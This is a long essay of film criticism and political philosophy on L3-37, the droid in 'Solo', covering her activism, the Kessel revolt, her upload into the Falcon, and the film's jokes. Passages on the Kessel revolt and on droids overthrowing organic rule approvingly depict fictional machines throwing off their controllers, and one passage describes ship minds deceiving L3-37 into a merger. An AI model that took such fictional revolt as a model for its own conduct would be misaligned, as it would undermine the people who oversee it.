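Phoebe Waller-Bridge, who plays L3-37, had never seen a *Star Wars* film when she auditioned. According to Romper's *Who Voices L3-37 In 'Solo'?*, she had to look up what a droid was. In Rural Mom's *SOLO* (2018), she recalls offering droid-like mannerisms on set and being told to be more natural. She describes L3-37 as "like a social justice warrior", with an agenda that goes beyond her own existence. Many people used that phrase in 2018 to mock activists, but Waller-Bridge meant it as praise. It fits L3-37 especially because she wears no restraining bolt, so most of her anger is on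 behalf of other droids.

Waller-Bridge gave the script full credit for the character's humour and heart, but the writers said she contributed to the lines, including L3-37's request for equal rights.

### Partner, employee or property?

In an interview with The Positive Mom, Waller-Bridge said that L3-37 started out as an astromech like R2-D2 and gave herself a voice and limbs. Her other parts come from protocol droids. She made herself bigger, faster and more flexible than the droids she met.

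L3-37's rebuilding of herself weakens one defence of droid ownership, that droids exist to do the jobs their makers had in mind. An astromech who gives herself legs and opinions is no longer what her maker intended. She is only partly self-made, though, since somebody presumably built the original astromech. The Playlist's *What Makes L3-37 The Secret Weapon Of ‘Solo’* (2018) notes that the film doesn't even imply that she built herself. Viewers had to learn it from the publicity.

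The publicity was also clearer than the film about her status. According to Entertainment Weekly's *Phoebe Waller-Bridge's Solo character is a self-made droid with moxie* (2018), she "belongs to no one". The film's best evidence is a short quarrel before the flight to Kessel. L3-37 is reluctant to go, and Han offers to take her seat. Lando says she is definitely going. She asks whether that is because he is her "organic overlord", and he says it is because he is her captain.

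Lando has a power over L3-37 that no captain has over a human co-pilot. This exchange makes her sound like an employee, who takes the captain's orders but can leave at the next port, but Lando then tells Han that he would have her memory wiped if she didn't have the best navigational database in the galaxy. He may well be teasing, since he adds a comment about her paintwork loudly enough for her to hear. But the joke works only if he could have her wiped, and his stated reason for not doing it is that she is useful.

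In most other ways L3-37 and Lando behave like partners. She makes fun of his flying, he depends on her maps, and on Kessel he runs into gunfire to fetch her. But the film never shows him paying her, and he agrees to the robbery without asking her.

The Playlist infers from L3-37's self-made body that she could have left Lando at any time. She probably could have, but Jawas round up stray droids in this galaxy, and a droid without an owner risks being claimed by whoever finds her first. L3-37 is safer next to a man whom strangers take for her owner. In Reactor's *I Wish Solo’s Female Characters Could Find Better Escape Routes* (2018), Natalie Zutter notes that even a self-made droid lives in a hierarchy that ranks her below organics. Zutter also thinks that L3-37 can speak up for droids partly because nobody has wiped her memory.

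L3-37 is Lando's partner by affection, though in practice she works for him. The film never shows him exercising ownership over her, but her freedom depends on his good will and on the protection she gets from being with him.

### The fighting pit

The audience first meets L3-37 at the lodge on Vandor, where a crowd watches droids fight in a cage. She demands to know how anyone can condone such savagery and shouts, "Droid rights! We are sentient!" (quoted in Nautilus). She rattles the cage, and the man who runs the fights confronts her. She has him by the face when Lando tells her to let go.

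L3-37 leaves the fight club with Lando, and the film shows no droid getting out of the cage because of her. The Playlist credits her with breaking up the club, but Zutter's view that before Kessel she is "all talk and no results" is closer to what happens on screen.

L3-37 argues in her shout that droids have rights because they can feel. This is close to the first premise of the inconsistency argument, though it leaves out the step from feeling to being a person. She doesn't need that step to oppose the fighting pit. Many countries forbid dogfighting because dogs suffer but still let people buy and sell dogs. If the lodge had closed its pit for similar reasons, the fighters would have been better off but would still have had owners.

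According to Wookieepedia, which draws on reference books as well as the film, L3-37 longs for a revolution in which droids overthrow organic rule and decide their own fates. The wider droid rights movement objects to cruelty, such as brutal working conditions and the daily risk that an injured droid will be thrown away. It also objects to the ways droids are controlled. Campaigners regard restraining bolts as a form of slavery, and they ask why anyone recommends memory wipes to remove personality quirks if droids have no personalities.

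### The revolt on Kessel

At the mines, Han and Chewbacca go below to get the coaxium, while L3-37 and Qi'ra, Han's former girlfriend, deal with the control room. A small droid wearing a restraining bolt is in L3-37's way at a control panel. She calls the bolt barbaric and pulls it off. The droid doesn't know what to do next, so she suggests that it free some other droids.

The droid frees others, and those droids free more. They wreck the control room in their excitement, and the uprising spreads to the organic miners. When Lando asks L3-37 what she has done, she tells him that she has found her "true purpose" and is so glad they took the job. She is still cheering on the revolt as the crew retreats to the *Falcon*. Then a blaster shot tears her apart. Lando carries what is left of her on board, and she shuts down in his arms.

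The Los Angeles Review of Books essay dismisses the revolt as a distraction to save Han and Lando, with no political aim. The revolt does help the robbers by keeping the guards busy, but the description is less fair to L3-37. By the essay's own account, she takes off the first bolt because a droid is blocking her path and she dislikes what she sees. At that moment she isn't planning a diversion or a revolution.

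As the revolt grows, L3-37's aim shifts from helping with the robbery to changing who has power over whom. She keeps going even after the crew has the fuel and is running for the ship, when the diversion is no longer needed. If she had cared only about the robbery, she would have been on board by then. Zutter describes her as so excited at finally achieving her dream that she doesn't notice the blaster that hits her.

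The revolt may not liberate anyone. Liberation is the lasting end of other people's power over someone, so that he can decide for himself what to do. Removing a bolt is a start, but a guard can weld on another. The film shows no ship for the freed droids and never returns to Kessel to show what became of them. Zutter says the droids who hear L3-37's speeches will forget them at their next tune-up. The freed droids could forget the revolt in the same way, while an organic slave whom the guards recaptured would at least remember having been free.

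As far as the film shows, L3-37 achieves a revolt but not a liberation. The droids gain a few minutes in which nobody controls them, and some of them use the time to free others. The revolt still matters, even if it fails. Most slave revolts in history failed, including that of Spartacus, and historians don't dismiss them as mere disturbances.

Chewbacca's story on Kessel runs alongside L3-37's. The Empire has enslaved many Wookiees and taken them from their home planet, Kashyyyk, and he has been searching for his people. When he sees guards beating chained Wookiees in the mine, he abandons the robbery to fight for them. The Los Angeles Review of Books rightly contrasts this with L3-37's offhand treatment of the first droid she frees, since Chewbacca gives up the robbery without knowing how the fight will turn out, while she frees the droid in passing.

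The comparison is a little hard on her, because the writers set up Chewbacca's search early in the film and gave the Wookiees somewhere to go. In Mur Lafferty's novelization of *Solo* (2018), a freed Wookiee named Sagwa tells Chewbacca that they are ready to take a shuttle home. Droids built in a factory have no homeworld like Kashyyyk to return to. Still, it would have taken only a few seconds to show some of them boarding a shuttle too. The film treats the Wookiees' freedom as important enough to show where it leads, but drops the droids' story once the *Falcon* has taken off.

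### The transfer

The stolen coaxium will explode unless the crew gets it to a refinery quickly. Imperial fighters are chasing them, and the only route short enough runs through a dangerous region of space that L3-37 knew how to navigate. Lando takes the neural core, roughly her brain, out of her wreckage, and he and Qi'ra connect it to the *Falcon*'s computer. The crew then finds the way out, but L3-37 never gets her body back.

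According to Lucasfilm, Lando uploaded L3-37's knowledge of maps and star systems, allowing her to live on in a new form. Spencer Kornhaber also found something hopeful in the ending. In the opening of his Atlantic essay, which KOLUMN Magazine reprinted, he observes that if droids resent their second-class status, audiences never hear about it until L3-37 arrives. He calls her a robot revolutionary. He writes that the transfer "nearly suggests a droid has a soul", and that she is certainly the soul of the film (quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books).

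Other critics were appalled. Birth.Movies.Death. describes her as "voiceless and enslaved". /Film's *'Solo: A Star Wars Story' Has One Truly Horrifying Moment* compares her fate to "White Christmas", an episode of *Black Mirror*. In the episode, a company copies people's minds into small egg-shaped devices to run their houses, and an employee torments the copies until they stop resisting. The episode treats this as horror, whereas *Solo* treats L3's transfer as a clever escape and a sort of consolation for Lando.

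The charge of enslavement depends on four claims: that L3-37 herself survives in the ship, that she didn't agree to be there, that she has little or no power to act or speak, and that whoever owns the ship therefore owns her. The hopeful readings depend equally on the first claim, because if only her maps are in the computer, she has neither been enslaved nor lived on.

### Does she survive?

Lucasfilm's account moves rather quickly from saying that L3-37's knowledge was uploaded to saying that she lives on. Preserving a navigator's knowledge doesn't mean that she survives. Birth.Movies.Death. allows that perhaps only her navigational routines went into the computer, but rejects this because Lando speaks of her as part of the ship and as making decisions inside it. He is grieving, though, and people say similar things about the dead.

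Vivian Kane at first assumed that the ship had received L3-37's abilities but not her full consciousness. In The Mary Sue's *Let’s Talk About What Solo: A Star Wars Story Did to Its Best Character*, she writes that a post from the official *Star Wars* Twitter account changed her mind. The post implied that C-3PO had been talking to L3-37 in *The Empire Strikes Back*, when he complains to Han about the peculiar dialect of the *Falcon*'s computer. /Film's *Let's Dwell On L3-37, One Of The Best (And Most Totally Doomed)* objects that her personality, the best thing about her, never shows in the ship. This is true of the older films, which were made before the character was created.

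The tie-in fiction nearly settles whether L3-37 survives the upload. In Lafferty's novelization, she finishes a thought that she began before she shut down, looks around for Lando, and discovers that she has no head but has cameras in every room. Her mind therefore continues from one body to the next. But she then merges with the minds already in the ship, and the passage ends by describing the result as something new, neither just the *Falcon* nor just L3. A literal reader might say that she survives the upload but is lost in the merger.

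The merger seems much less complete in Brittany N. Williams's story "Faith in an Old Friend" (2020), set during *The Empire Strikes Back*. L3-37 shares the computer with two other droid minds, V5-T and ED-4, and the three call themselves the Millennium Collective. She has refused to give up her name, and she remembers Lando, jokes about C-3PO and misses her old shoulders. She is therefore still L3-37 by any of the usual theories of personal identity.

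### Did she consent?

Nobody in the film asks L3-37 whether she wants to be uploaded, and she is in no condition to answer. /Film complains that everyone agrees to the upload without pausing to consider what it will mean for her.

The emergency is a good defence of the upload itself. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient whose life is in danger, on the assumption that she would want to live, and here everyone else on board was in danger too. L3-37's convictions give some reason to doubt that she would have agreed, much as a card refusing blood transfusions would for a human patient. But she had never ruled out this particular operation, and she was used to plugging herself into the ship. Lando had a few minutes to decide, and it's hard to blame him for connecting her.

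That defence applies only until the ship is safe. A surgeon who has saved a patient without her consent must ask her what she wants once she can answer, but nobody on the *Falcon* asks L3. Emmet Asher-Perrin's review *Solo: A Star Wars Story is Charming If a Bit Lazy* (2018) and Zutter's essay raise the hope that Lando will later put her into a new body, which would have been the natural thing to offer. The C-3PO scene shows that, at least by then, a protocol droid could have asked the ship's computer whether it wanted to remain one.

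Lafferty's novelization includes the conversation missing from the film, though L3-37 has it with the *Falcon* rather than with her friends. The ship's minds tell her she can die as the liberator of the droids on Kessel, or join them in the ship and save everyone on board. She answers, "And be a slave inside a ship forever? No thank you." They reply that being a ship isn't so bad. She objects that a ship goes wherever its pilot tells it to, and they remind her that she did the same as a co-pilot. She says that was different because she could leave at any time, and they point out that she never did.

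Then she notices that the reboot is almost finished and accuses them of tricking her. They insist that they could not have joined with her without her consent, and that she decided some time ago without admitting it.

/Film's *'Solo' Novelization Reveals What Happened To L3 After She Was Uploaded* suggested that this scene might reassure readers or horrify them even more. Kate Gardner of The Mary Sue thought the excerpts from the novel mostly amplified what she already disliked about the film, in which L3-37 "ends up enslaved" on the ship.

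The pressure on L3-37 doesn't by itself make her consent worthless. A climber with a crushed arm may have to choose between amputation and death, but her agreement to the operation is still real because the surgeon didn't drop the rock, just as the *Falcon* didn't shoot L3-37. In the same novel, the crime lord Dryden Vos tells Qi'ra that she will stay with his syndicate or die, and offers her fine things and interesting work if she accepts. The two scenes are uncomfortably alike, but Vos's offer is a threat in a way the *Falcon*'s isn't, because he is the one who would kill her.

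The trick is a more serious problem because L3-37's only clear answer is no. The minds in the ship keep her talking while the process goes on, then tell her that it could not have gone on without her agreement. They treat the merger itself as proof that she consented, and she has no way to dispute it. The claim that she had already secretly decided is no better, since anyone could use it to override any refusal.

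On a kinder reading, L3-37 loves Lando, who will die if she refuses, and she may have decided to agree while she was still arguing. People sometimes discover what they want by noticing what they have done. Lafferty seems to have intended something like this, because she said she wanted the droid's "death or transformation" to be meaningful. But the writers could have removed any doubt by having L3-37 say yes.

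### Can she still act or speak?

Critics writing in 2018 imagined L3-37 as almost completely silent in the *Falcon*. Birth.Movies.Death. has her communicate only through the navigation screen. It also looks for signs of her in the older films, and some of them suggest that she can still act on her own wishes. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, the *Falcon* leads Han to consider Lando's city above the planet Bespin as a refuge, which could be L3-37 trying to get back to Lando. When the ship won't do what Han wants, perhaps she is refusing an order. Birth.Movies.Death. then imagines Han and Chewbacca's repairs as torture to make her comply.

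Punch Drunk Critics' *‘Solo’ And The Ridiculous Outrage Over L3-37* uses the same kind of evidence to defend the film. It argues that L3-37 is not a passive observer of what Han and Lando do. Because the *Falcon* is the heart and soul of the rebel forces, she is too, and her story continues through several more films. The idea is attractive, and it gives a droid an even larger share in the rebels' victory than R2-D2 already has. But it shows only that her work matters, and someone can be indispensable to a cause without having any say in whether she serves it.

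Williams's story gives the fullest picture of what she can do. She sees and hears through the ship's cameras and sensors, and she talks to the other two minds and sometimes to R2-D2, whom she likes. When C-3PO plugs in to ask about the broken hyperdrive, she tells him it has been pulverized and Han should stop being cheap and replace it. C-3PO passes on the diagnosis and complains about the dialect. She can speak, but Han hears her only through C-3PO, who finds her rude.

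She continues her campaign in a small way inside the computer. The minds already there had merged into one, with no interest in what they might once have been. L3-37 showed them that they could be individuals and still work together, and she made sure that they had names. This may be her most lasting liberation, since nothing in the story suggests that the other two merge again into one anonymous mind.

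Disturbingly, the story also describes V5-T as a transport droid of the type installed in every freighter of the *Falcon*'s model. If the others are like V5-T, each of those ships has a mind in its computer that could have a name, and L3-37's fate is unusual only because the audience knew her beforehand.

Neither Williams's story nor the films show whether L3-37 can refuse to fly. In the story, she honestly reports the broken hyperdrive and wants Han to fix it, so the breakdown is not a protest. She has no way to leave the ship on her own. Even if she could shut the engines down in mid-flight, she would be risking her own life along with her passengers'.

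### Does owning the ship mean owning her?

At the end of *Solo*, Han and Lando play sabacc, a card game, for the *Falcon*. Lando has been cheating with a card up his sleeve, but Han has stolen it and wins. During the game Han says of the ship, "She belongs with me," and nobody mentions L3-37.

L3-37 can't leave the Millennium Falcon, which makes her position closer to a serf's than a tenant's. Living inside something that other people buy and sell doesn't by itself make a person property. Tenants don't belong to whoever buys their house, and they can move out. A serf's obligations tied him to an estate, and a lord who sold or gambled away the land passed on the serfs with it, even if no one mentioned them in the bargain.

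Whoever holds the *Falcon* decides where L3-37 goes, what work she does, whether her sensors get repaired and whether the computer is wiped. As Zutter puts it, she becomes property that passes from one owner to the next. Between *Return of the Jedi* and *The Force Awakens*, thieves steal the ship and it ends up in a scrap dealer's yard. These owners presumably don't know she is there, but Han and Lando do, because they were on board when she was transferred to the ship's computer. Lando told L3-37 that he was only her captain, and then he wagered her, as the gangster Gardulla once wagered Anakin and his mother.

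Lando's best excuse would be that he believed only L3-37's maps had survived. That is possible in the film alone, in which case he gambled away only a ship with sad associations. The novelization and Williams's story remove this excuse, or at least make his belief false, by confirming that she is still conscious in the ship. They were probably meant to reassure readers who were fond of her, and in one way they do, since she has company, a sense of humour and even some influence over the other minds on board. But they also mean that Lando lost her along with the ship in a card game.

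## What the jokes about droid freedom laugh at

L3-37 argues for droid rights in *Solo*, but the film plays many of her lines for laughs, and critics disagree about what the audience is laughing at. If viewers are laughing at the idea of a droid with rights, the film supports the owners' view even though L3-37 argues against it. The jokes don't weaken her argument if viewers are laughing at Lando or enjoying her wit.

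### Three accounts of laughter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes three traditional theories of laughter. The superiority theory holds that laughter expresses a feeling of being better than someone else, which Thomas Hobbes called "sudden glory". Plato thought people were ridiculous when they didn't know themselves, for instance when they imagined they were richer or more virtuous than they were. The incongruity theory, which now dominates, holds that people laugh at something that clashes with their expectations. The relief theory holds that laughter releases nervous energy. In Sigmund Freud's version, we sometimes prepare to feel pity, find that we don't need it, and release the energy by laughing. Few scholars still accept this account of nervous energy, but Freud's remark about pity is useful for understanding jokes about droids.

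None of the three theories explains all laughter. Francis Hutcheson pointed out in the 18th century that a gentleman in a coach who passes beggars knows he is better off than they are but is unlikely to be amused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the theories need not compete, since each may describe a different aspect of humour.

The butt of a joke is the person or idea that an audience must look down on for the joke to work. A pun may have no butt. The butt can be the speaker, as in a story Søren Kierkegaard liked about a baker who tells a begging woman that he can't give her anything. He explains that he recently had to send someone else away with nothing, and that one can't give to everybody.

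One way to find the butt of a joke is to ask what a listener must believe to laugh at it. James Beattie, an early incongruity theorist, noticed that pity, indignation and moral disapproval stop people from laughing. A joke about an injustice therefore works only if something suppresses those feelings. For example, the audience may doubt that the injustice is real, or the victim may be making the joke herself.

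### "Equal rights?"

As Lando leaves the cockpit, he asks L3-37 whether she needs anything, and she suggests equal rights. She answers his offer of a small favor by asking for a change to the whole galaxy. Fandom's *10 Funniest Lines From ‘Solo’* explains that she has been angry about restraining bolts and droid fights all along, so it is funny when she answers "without missing a beat".

People can support droid rights and still find this funny. Suppose a husband in 1910, on his way to the shops, asks his wife whether she needs anything, and she says, "The vote?" She is being witty, and if the joke is on anyone, it is on her husband, who was thinking of groceries.

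Lando's reaction complicates this. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books essay, he pauses, rolls his eyes and walks away. He has evidently heard this many times, and his weariness encourages the audience to find her tiresome too. An audience in 1910 might have rolled its eyes along with the husband, while a modern one would think less of him. Similarly, viewers who regard droids as appliances see a robot repeating her pet complaint, while others notice that Lando asked a question and ignored the answer.

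In The Positive Mom's *This Is The Droid You’re Looking For! Interview With Phoebe Waller-Bridge*, Waller-Bridge, who helped with the line, described how the cast improvised. After they filmed a scene as written, Jon Kasdan would ask whether anyone had other ideas, and the crew shot a take of anything good. An actor looking for a sharper answer for her own character probably wants the audience to like the character for it.

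Chaw quotes the line as typical of a character he calls a "clumsy mouthpiece" for progressive beliefs. He complains that the film endorses her views too crudely, which is nearly the opposite of complaining that it mocks her.

### The memory-wipe remark

Lando tells Han that he would have L3-37's memory wiped if it weren't for her navigational database. The remark is a version of the old joke about the husband who would leave his wife if she weren't such a good cook. The Los Angeles Review of Books interprets it similarly, as a man talking about a nagging woman who is too useful to get rid of. L3-37 is the butt of the joke, which works only if the audience sees her complaints as a nuisance.

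The audience must also believe either that a memory wipe does no great harm or that Lando doesn't mean it. Unlike the husband in the old joke, who can only leave, Lando could have most of his co-pilot's past erased at the next port. Even Bail Organa, a kinder man, orders this for C-3PO.

A more generous viewer can see Lando as the butt of the joke, a vain man who pretends to keep his closest friend for her maps. Waller-Bridge said the two respect each other and drive each other crazy. In the MovieQuotesandMore transcript, L3-37 answers back, calling him "Landonis" and warning him not to press that button with her. Lando later runs into gunfire for her, which supports this view, but when the joke comes, the audience has known the pair for only a few minutes.

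Hypable's *Do droids deserve emancipation?* (2018) acknowledges that the remark is playful but still calls it uncomfortable, because the people around L3-37 tolerate her views only as long as she does her job. This is the hardest of her scenes to defend, since it works only if the audience doesn't take seriously a threat that droids in this galaxy have good reason to fear.

### Lando's supposed love

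During the flight, L3-37 confides to Qi'ra that Lando is in love with her and that she isn't sure she feels the same way. Qi'ra can barely keep from laughing. Here L3-37 looks like Plato's ridiculous person, someone with too high an opinion of herself. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the punchline is that a robot thought herself worthy of love and imagined the whole relationship, as sentimental women supposedly do.

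But L3-37 has the last word. When Qi'ra asks how a romance with Lando would work, L3-37 assures her that it works, which leaves Qi'ra and the audience trying to picture it. The scene is also funny without mocking anyone, because it is a familiar kind of conversation about an absent man, and one of the speakers is a droid who built herself from spare parts.

Several critics believed her. The Playlist thought she was implying a romantic and perhaps sexual relationship. Gavia Baker-Whitelaw, reviewing the film for The Daily Dot, thought Lando's deepest relationship was with his droid. Gizmodo Australia treated the conversation as evidence that droids are capable of emotional and physical intimacy.

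The joke about L3-37 and Lando has little to do with rights directly, since a man can love someone he owns and a droid could deserve her freedom even if nobody loved her. It still does her cause some harm, because viewers who think she is deluded about Lando may suspect that she is deluded about droids as well.

### The freed droid's question

On Kessel, L3-37 pulls off a small droid's restraining bolt and congratulates it on its liberation. The droid beeps, and she says she doesn't know, then tells it to free its brothers and sisters "or something". The audience understands only her half of the exchange and has to infer from her answer that the droid asked what to do now.

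The joke may be on the droid. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' sarcastic summary, if we did free our slaves, they wouldn't know what to do with themselves. Defenders of American slavery argued this in earnest, and Mari Wolf based the ending of her 1952 story on it. Or the joke may be on L3-37, who has been loudly demanding liberation but has no idea what comes after it. Many campaigners would recognize themselves in that, and people can find it funny without thinking the droid was better off with the bolt.

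The droid's question is also sensible. A prisoner released after thirty years might ask the same thing, and nobody would take it as a reason to lock him up again. Gizmodo Australia agrees that *Solo* plays the moment for laughs but says it shows how unusual L3-37's thinking is for a droid.

The next minute of the film undercuts the joke about helpless slaves. Unlike Wolf's androids, which go back to work within a day, this droid starts freeing others at once and is good at it. The droids it frees go on to free more, without L3-37 there to direct each of them. That weakens the objection that the first droid, by acting on her suggestion, has only exchanged one boss for another.

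### The older comedy of C-3PO's suffering

Before L3-37, much of the saga's droid comedy came at C-3PO's expense. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, he wanders into the wrong room in Lando's city and stormtroopers shoot him to pieces. Chewbacca collects the parts, puts the droid's head on backwards and carries him in a net on his back while C-3PO complains.

Freud's idea that we laugh when our pity turns out to be unneeded fits these scenes well. His example was a Mark Twain story about a brother who was building a road when a charge of dynamite blew him high into the air. When he came down, his employer docked him half a day's pay for being absent from work. The listener is about to feel sorry for the man when the story becomes too silly for pity. Similarly, C-3PO talks about his own dismemberment like a hotel guest complaining about his room, and the audience stops pitying him and laughs at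 his fussiness. The joke works only if the audience believes that he has suffered no lasting harm.

Jokes about C-3PO make light of what happens to him, but they don't dismiss a demand for change, because he never makes one. He says that droids seem to be made to suffer and calls it their lot in life. L3-37 demands that somebody change the same conditions. Laughing at her can therefore dismiss both her and her grievance, which makes her comedy riskier than his.

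It also gives her more dignity. C-3PO is a clown who rarely means to be funny, while L3-37 makes jokes, usually about someone with more power than she has. MovieWeb also contrasts her comic relief sharply with his. When the man who runs the droid fights threatens to flip her switch, she wishes him luck finding it, and the audience laughs at him. Critics of the superiority theory point to Charlie Chaplin and Buster Keaton, whose audiences laugh at stunts they could never perform. L3-37's comebacks are funny in much the same way.

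### Mockery, parody, affection or evasion?

The harshest reading is that the film mocks activists, and women in particular. The Los Angeles Review of Books argues that L3-37's lines about droid rights "all land as punchlines", and compares her presence to a selfie in a "FEMINIST" T-shirt. She shouts about rights without telling the audience anything about them. Baker-Whitelaw had expected to love L3-37 but found almost every line was an angry comment about droid rights, often played for laughs. She thought K-2SO was better written. Mediaversity says the film largely treats L3-37 as a joke, although she raises uncomfortable points.

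"All" is too strong. The essay itself describes L3-37 as earnest when she screams that the droids in the fighting pit are sentient, and she isn't joking when she calls the bolt barbaric. The charge of sexism also fits some of the jokes better than others. The memory-wipe remark relies on the stock figure of the nag, and the talk with Qi'ra relies on that of the woman who imagines that men adore her. "Equal rights?" and the freed droid's question would work just as well with a male voice.

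The essay also criticizes reviewers for calling L3-37 "feisty" and writing of her "sass", words that make an angry woman sound manageable. Fandom's list supports this point by calling her "sassy", although that is evidence more about the film's reception than about the film.

Perhaps the jokes parody activists' style without opposing their cause. L3-37 asks Lando whether he is her "organic overlord", speaks of brothers and sisters, and pumps her fist in the air as she runs for the ship. This style is familiar from student political meetings, and activists may enjoy the imitation most. But someone who teases a friend about her slogans has usually heard her arguments too, and *Solo* gives its audience the slogans with very little argument.

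L3-37's admirers think the film is fond of her and that she is right. In The Atlantic's *The Soul of Solo Is a Droid* (2018), Kornhaber affectionately suggests that one might call her the saga's "first woke bot". The Playlist considers her the most fully formed robot character in *Star Wars*. Gizmodo Australia says she was right to think droids deserve the same protections and opportunities as organics.

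The filmmakers' statements support the admirers. Jon Kasdan called L3-37 an engine "not just for comedy, but for point of view", according to MovieWeb, and said that he and his father had modelled her on strong-willed women in their own lives. Both Kasdans told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that even the film's first directors, who were known for comedies, had not set out to make *Solo* an outright comedy. Writers promoting a film tend to speak well of its characters, but nothing in these statements suggests contempt for L3-37 or her cause. Good intentions don't determine how the jokes work, though, and Chaw, who accepts that the makers meant her as a compliment, finds the result patronizing.

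The reading that explains the most is that *Solo* raises a serious question and then drops it. Hypable calls L3-37's dilemma a strange choice for a fun ride full of comic relief, and questions why the films set after *Solo* show no sign of droid unrest. In the Reactor review of the film, Emmet Asher-Perrin complains more broadly that the saga is frank about slavery and suffering but skips over the consequences with "well-placed jibes and flashy heroism".

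"Equal rights?" is a good example of this because it ends the conversation. L3-37 mentions the largest question in the film, the audience laughs, and Lando leaves the room. The joke doesn't require anyone to despise her, so it is compatible with what the Kasdans said. It also explains why admirers, who are impressed that a *Star Wars* film raised the question at all, can cite the same lines as critics who are annoyed that it went no further.

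### Hermione's society for house-elves

Three of these critics compare L3-37 with the house-elves of J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. House-elves are small, intelligent beings who must serve the wizarding families that own them unless their owner gives them clothes. In the fourth book, Harry's friend Hermione Granger founds the Society for the Promotion of Elfish Welfare, whose initials spell S.P.E.W. Their friend Ron laughs at it, and so do most readers.

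The Los Angeles Review of Books argues that Rowling has set her readers up to laugh at S.P.E.W. despite having reasons to take it seriously. Two books earlier, they met Dobby, an elf whose owner beats him and who punishes himself for his mistakes, and they have learned that Hermione is usually right. Dobby's death, which the seventh book treats with full seriousness, makes the laughter harder to defend.

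A story can make an audience regret a laugh. The joke first relies on something they half believe, for instance that a campaign for servants who seem content is absurd, and a later event shows that belief to be false or cruel. The event must matter enough in the story for the audience to notice, and it must concern the belief that made the joke funny. A sad death alone is not enough, since people can weep for a character and still think her politics were silly.

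Rowling goes further than the essay mentions. Before the final battle at the school, Ron remembers the house-elves in the kitchens and wants to get them out, because wizards can't order elves to die for them. Ron, who had laughed at S.P.E.W., now takes Hermione's side, and she kisses him. But the books don't follow this through. Most of the elves in the fourth book are offended at being offered freedom, and after the battle Harry wonders whether the elf he inherited might bring him a sandwich.

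L3-37 also reminds Chaw of Dobby, but he says the film adaptations were smart to leave out the elf's storyline, and he counts the resemblance against her. Hypable compares her scenes to S.P.E.W. but finds them less funny and much more uncomfortable.

### Does *Solo* make its audience regret laughing?

Solo comes closest to questioning its own jokes when L3-37, who believed Lando loved her, dies in his arms. Anyone who laughed with Qi'ra at that belief has reason to reconsider. The Los Angeles Review of Books dismisses this moment because the death is swift and Lando sheds a tear or two and moves on. That undersells the scene. Lando has risked his life to reach her, and his grief is good evidence that she understood him better than Qi'ra did. But the scene only corrects a belief about his feelings, and doesn't strengthen her claim about rights.

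The memory-wipe remark had more potential. Lando says he keeps L3-37 for her navigational database. After she dies, he and the others take her neural core from the wreckage because they need that database, so his joke comes true in an ugly way. A single look or line could have shown him remembering it, and the audience would have remembered laughing. The film hurries on with the escape instead, and viewers have to make the connection themselves.

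The revolt corrects any feeling of superiority to the freed droid by showing that droids can act on their freedom. But it comes too soon, before anyone has felt superior for long, and the film doesn't develop it, dropping the droids when the *Falcon* leaves.

Nobody answers "Equal rights?" Lando mourns his friend but doesn't take up her cause, and neither Han nor Qi'ra says anything about droids like what Ron says about the elves. Birth.Movies.Death. concludes from her fate that the film seems to side with the man who runs the droid fights. That is too harsh, since the film presents him as a brute and the revolt as a triumph. But the ending would do little to change the mind of a viewer who thought her cause was silly at the start.

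*Solo* is a prequel, and audiences already knew that droids would still have owners ten years later, so L3-37 could not win. The writers could still have let Lando change his mind, because a private regret would have fitted easily into the years between *Solo* and *The Empire Strikes Back*, his next film in the story's timeline.

Some viewers came to regret laughing, or were too uneasy to laugh. Hypable's writer felt it was somehow wrong to find L3-37 funny once her speech began to resemble that of oppressed groups in the real world. But the writer felt this discomfort in every scene about equal rights, well before any reversal in the plot, and attributed it to memories of Harry Potter and of real campaigns whose demands people ignored. *Solo* does little to trouble viewers who don't bring such memories to it.

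### What audience research could add

A handful of reviews can't show what most people in the cinema were laughing at. Researchers have studied this question for another comedy, the American sitcom *All in the Family*, whose makers meant audiences to laugh at Archie Bunker, a bigot. In 1974, the psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach published a survey of American teenagers and Canadian adults who knew the show. The more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie and to think that he came out on top, so who viewers were laughing at depended on what they already believed.

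A similar study of *Solo* could ask people what they think of droids and of political activists, show them L3-37's scenes, and then ask who looked foolish in each one. If viewers who dislike activists named L3-37 and the others named Lando, but both groups laughed equally, the jokes would be open to both readings. If nearly everyone named L3-37, the charge of mockery would be much stronger.

An experiment could show half the viewers a version of the "Equal rights?" scene that cuts away before Lando rolls his eyes. Both groups would hear the same words, so any difference in whom they found ridiculous would come from his reaction. Asking both groups a week later whether droids in *Star Wars* should have rights would also test whether laughing at the line makes people more willing to consider the idea or quicker to dismiss it.

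## Kind owners, willing servants and free droids

Some viewers take L3-37's complaints seriously and still see nothing wrong with R2-D2's life with Luke. Luke cleans him, confides in him and takes him into battle, and R2-D2 seems to enjoy most of it. These viewers would agree that Jabba's torture room is an outrage, but they doubt the third premise of the inconsistency argument, that owning a person is wrong however kind the owner. They think a droid has a grievance only if somebody treats him badly.

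### The gentle master

The best-known argument against this view comes from a theory of political freedom. Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) starts with the Roman slave, who depended on his master's will however much leeway the master gave him. For Pettit, someone interferes with a choice if he removes, replaces or misrepresents an option, or credibly threatens to do so. He dominates the chooser if he has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if he never uses it. A dominated person may do as he likes for years, but only by permission, and Pettit calls this latitude rather than liberty. The choices that matter most are those people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to run their own affairs. A droid's owner has power over all of these.

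The usual illustration is a slave with a gentle master, an image that Pettit traces to the Romans in an interview with Persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, if freedom means only that nobody gets in one's way, a slave would become freer as he got better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side. Most people would say he was better off but no freer. R2-D2 reads Luke well enough to talk him into removing the restraining bolt, but he still belongs to Luke when Luke catches up with him the next day.

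Luke is gentle in small ways too. When C-3PO calls him "Sir Luke", he laughs and says it's just Luke. But that same evening he uses the caller to summon C-3PO out of hiding.

A critic can fairly ask what harm an unused power does. If Luke is certain never to wipe R2-D2's memory, R2-D2's days are the same as they would be if Luke couldn't. Since William Paley in 1785, critics have suspected that "non-domination" is only an obscure name for being reasonably sure that nobody will interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit replies that improving a master's character can protect a servant, but only reducing the master's power over the servant makes the servant freer.

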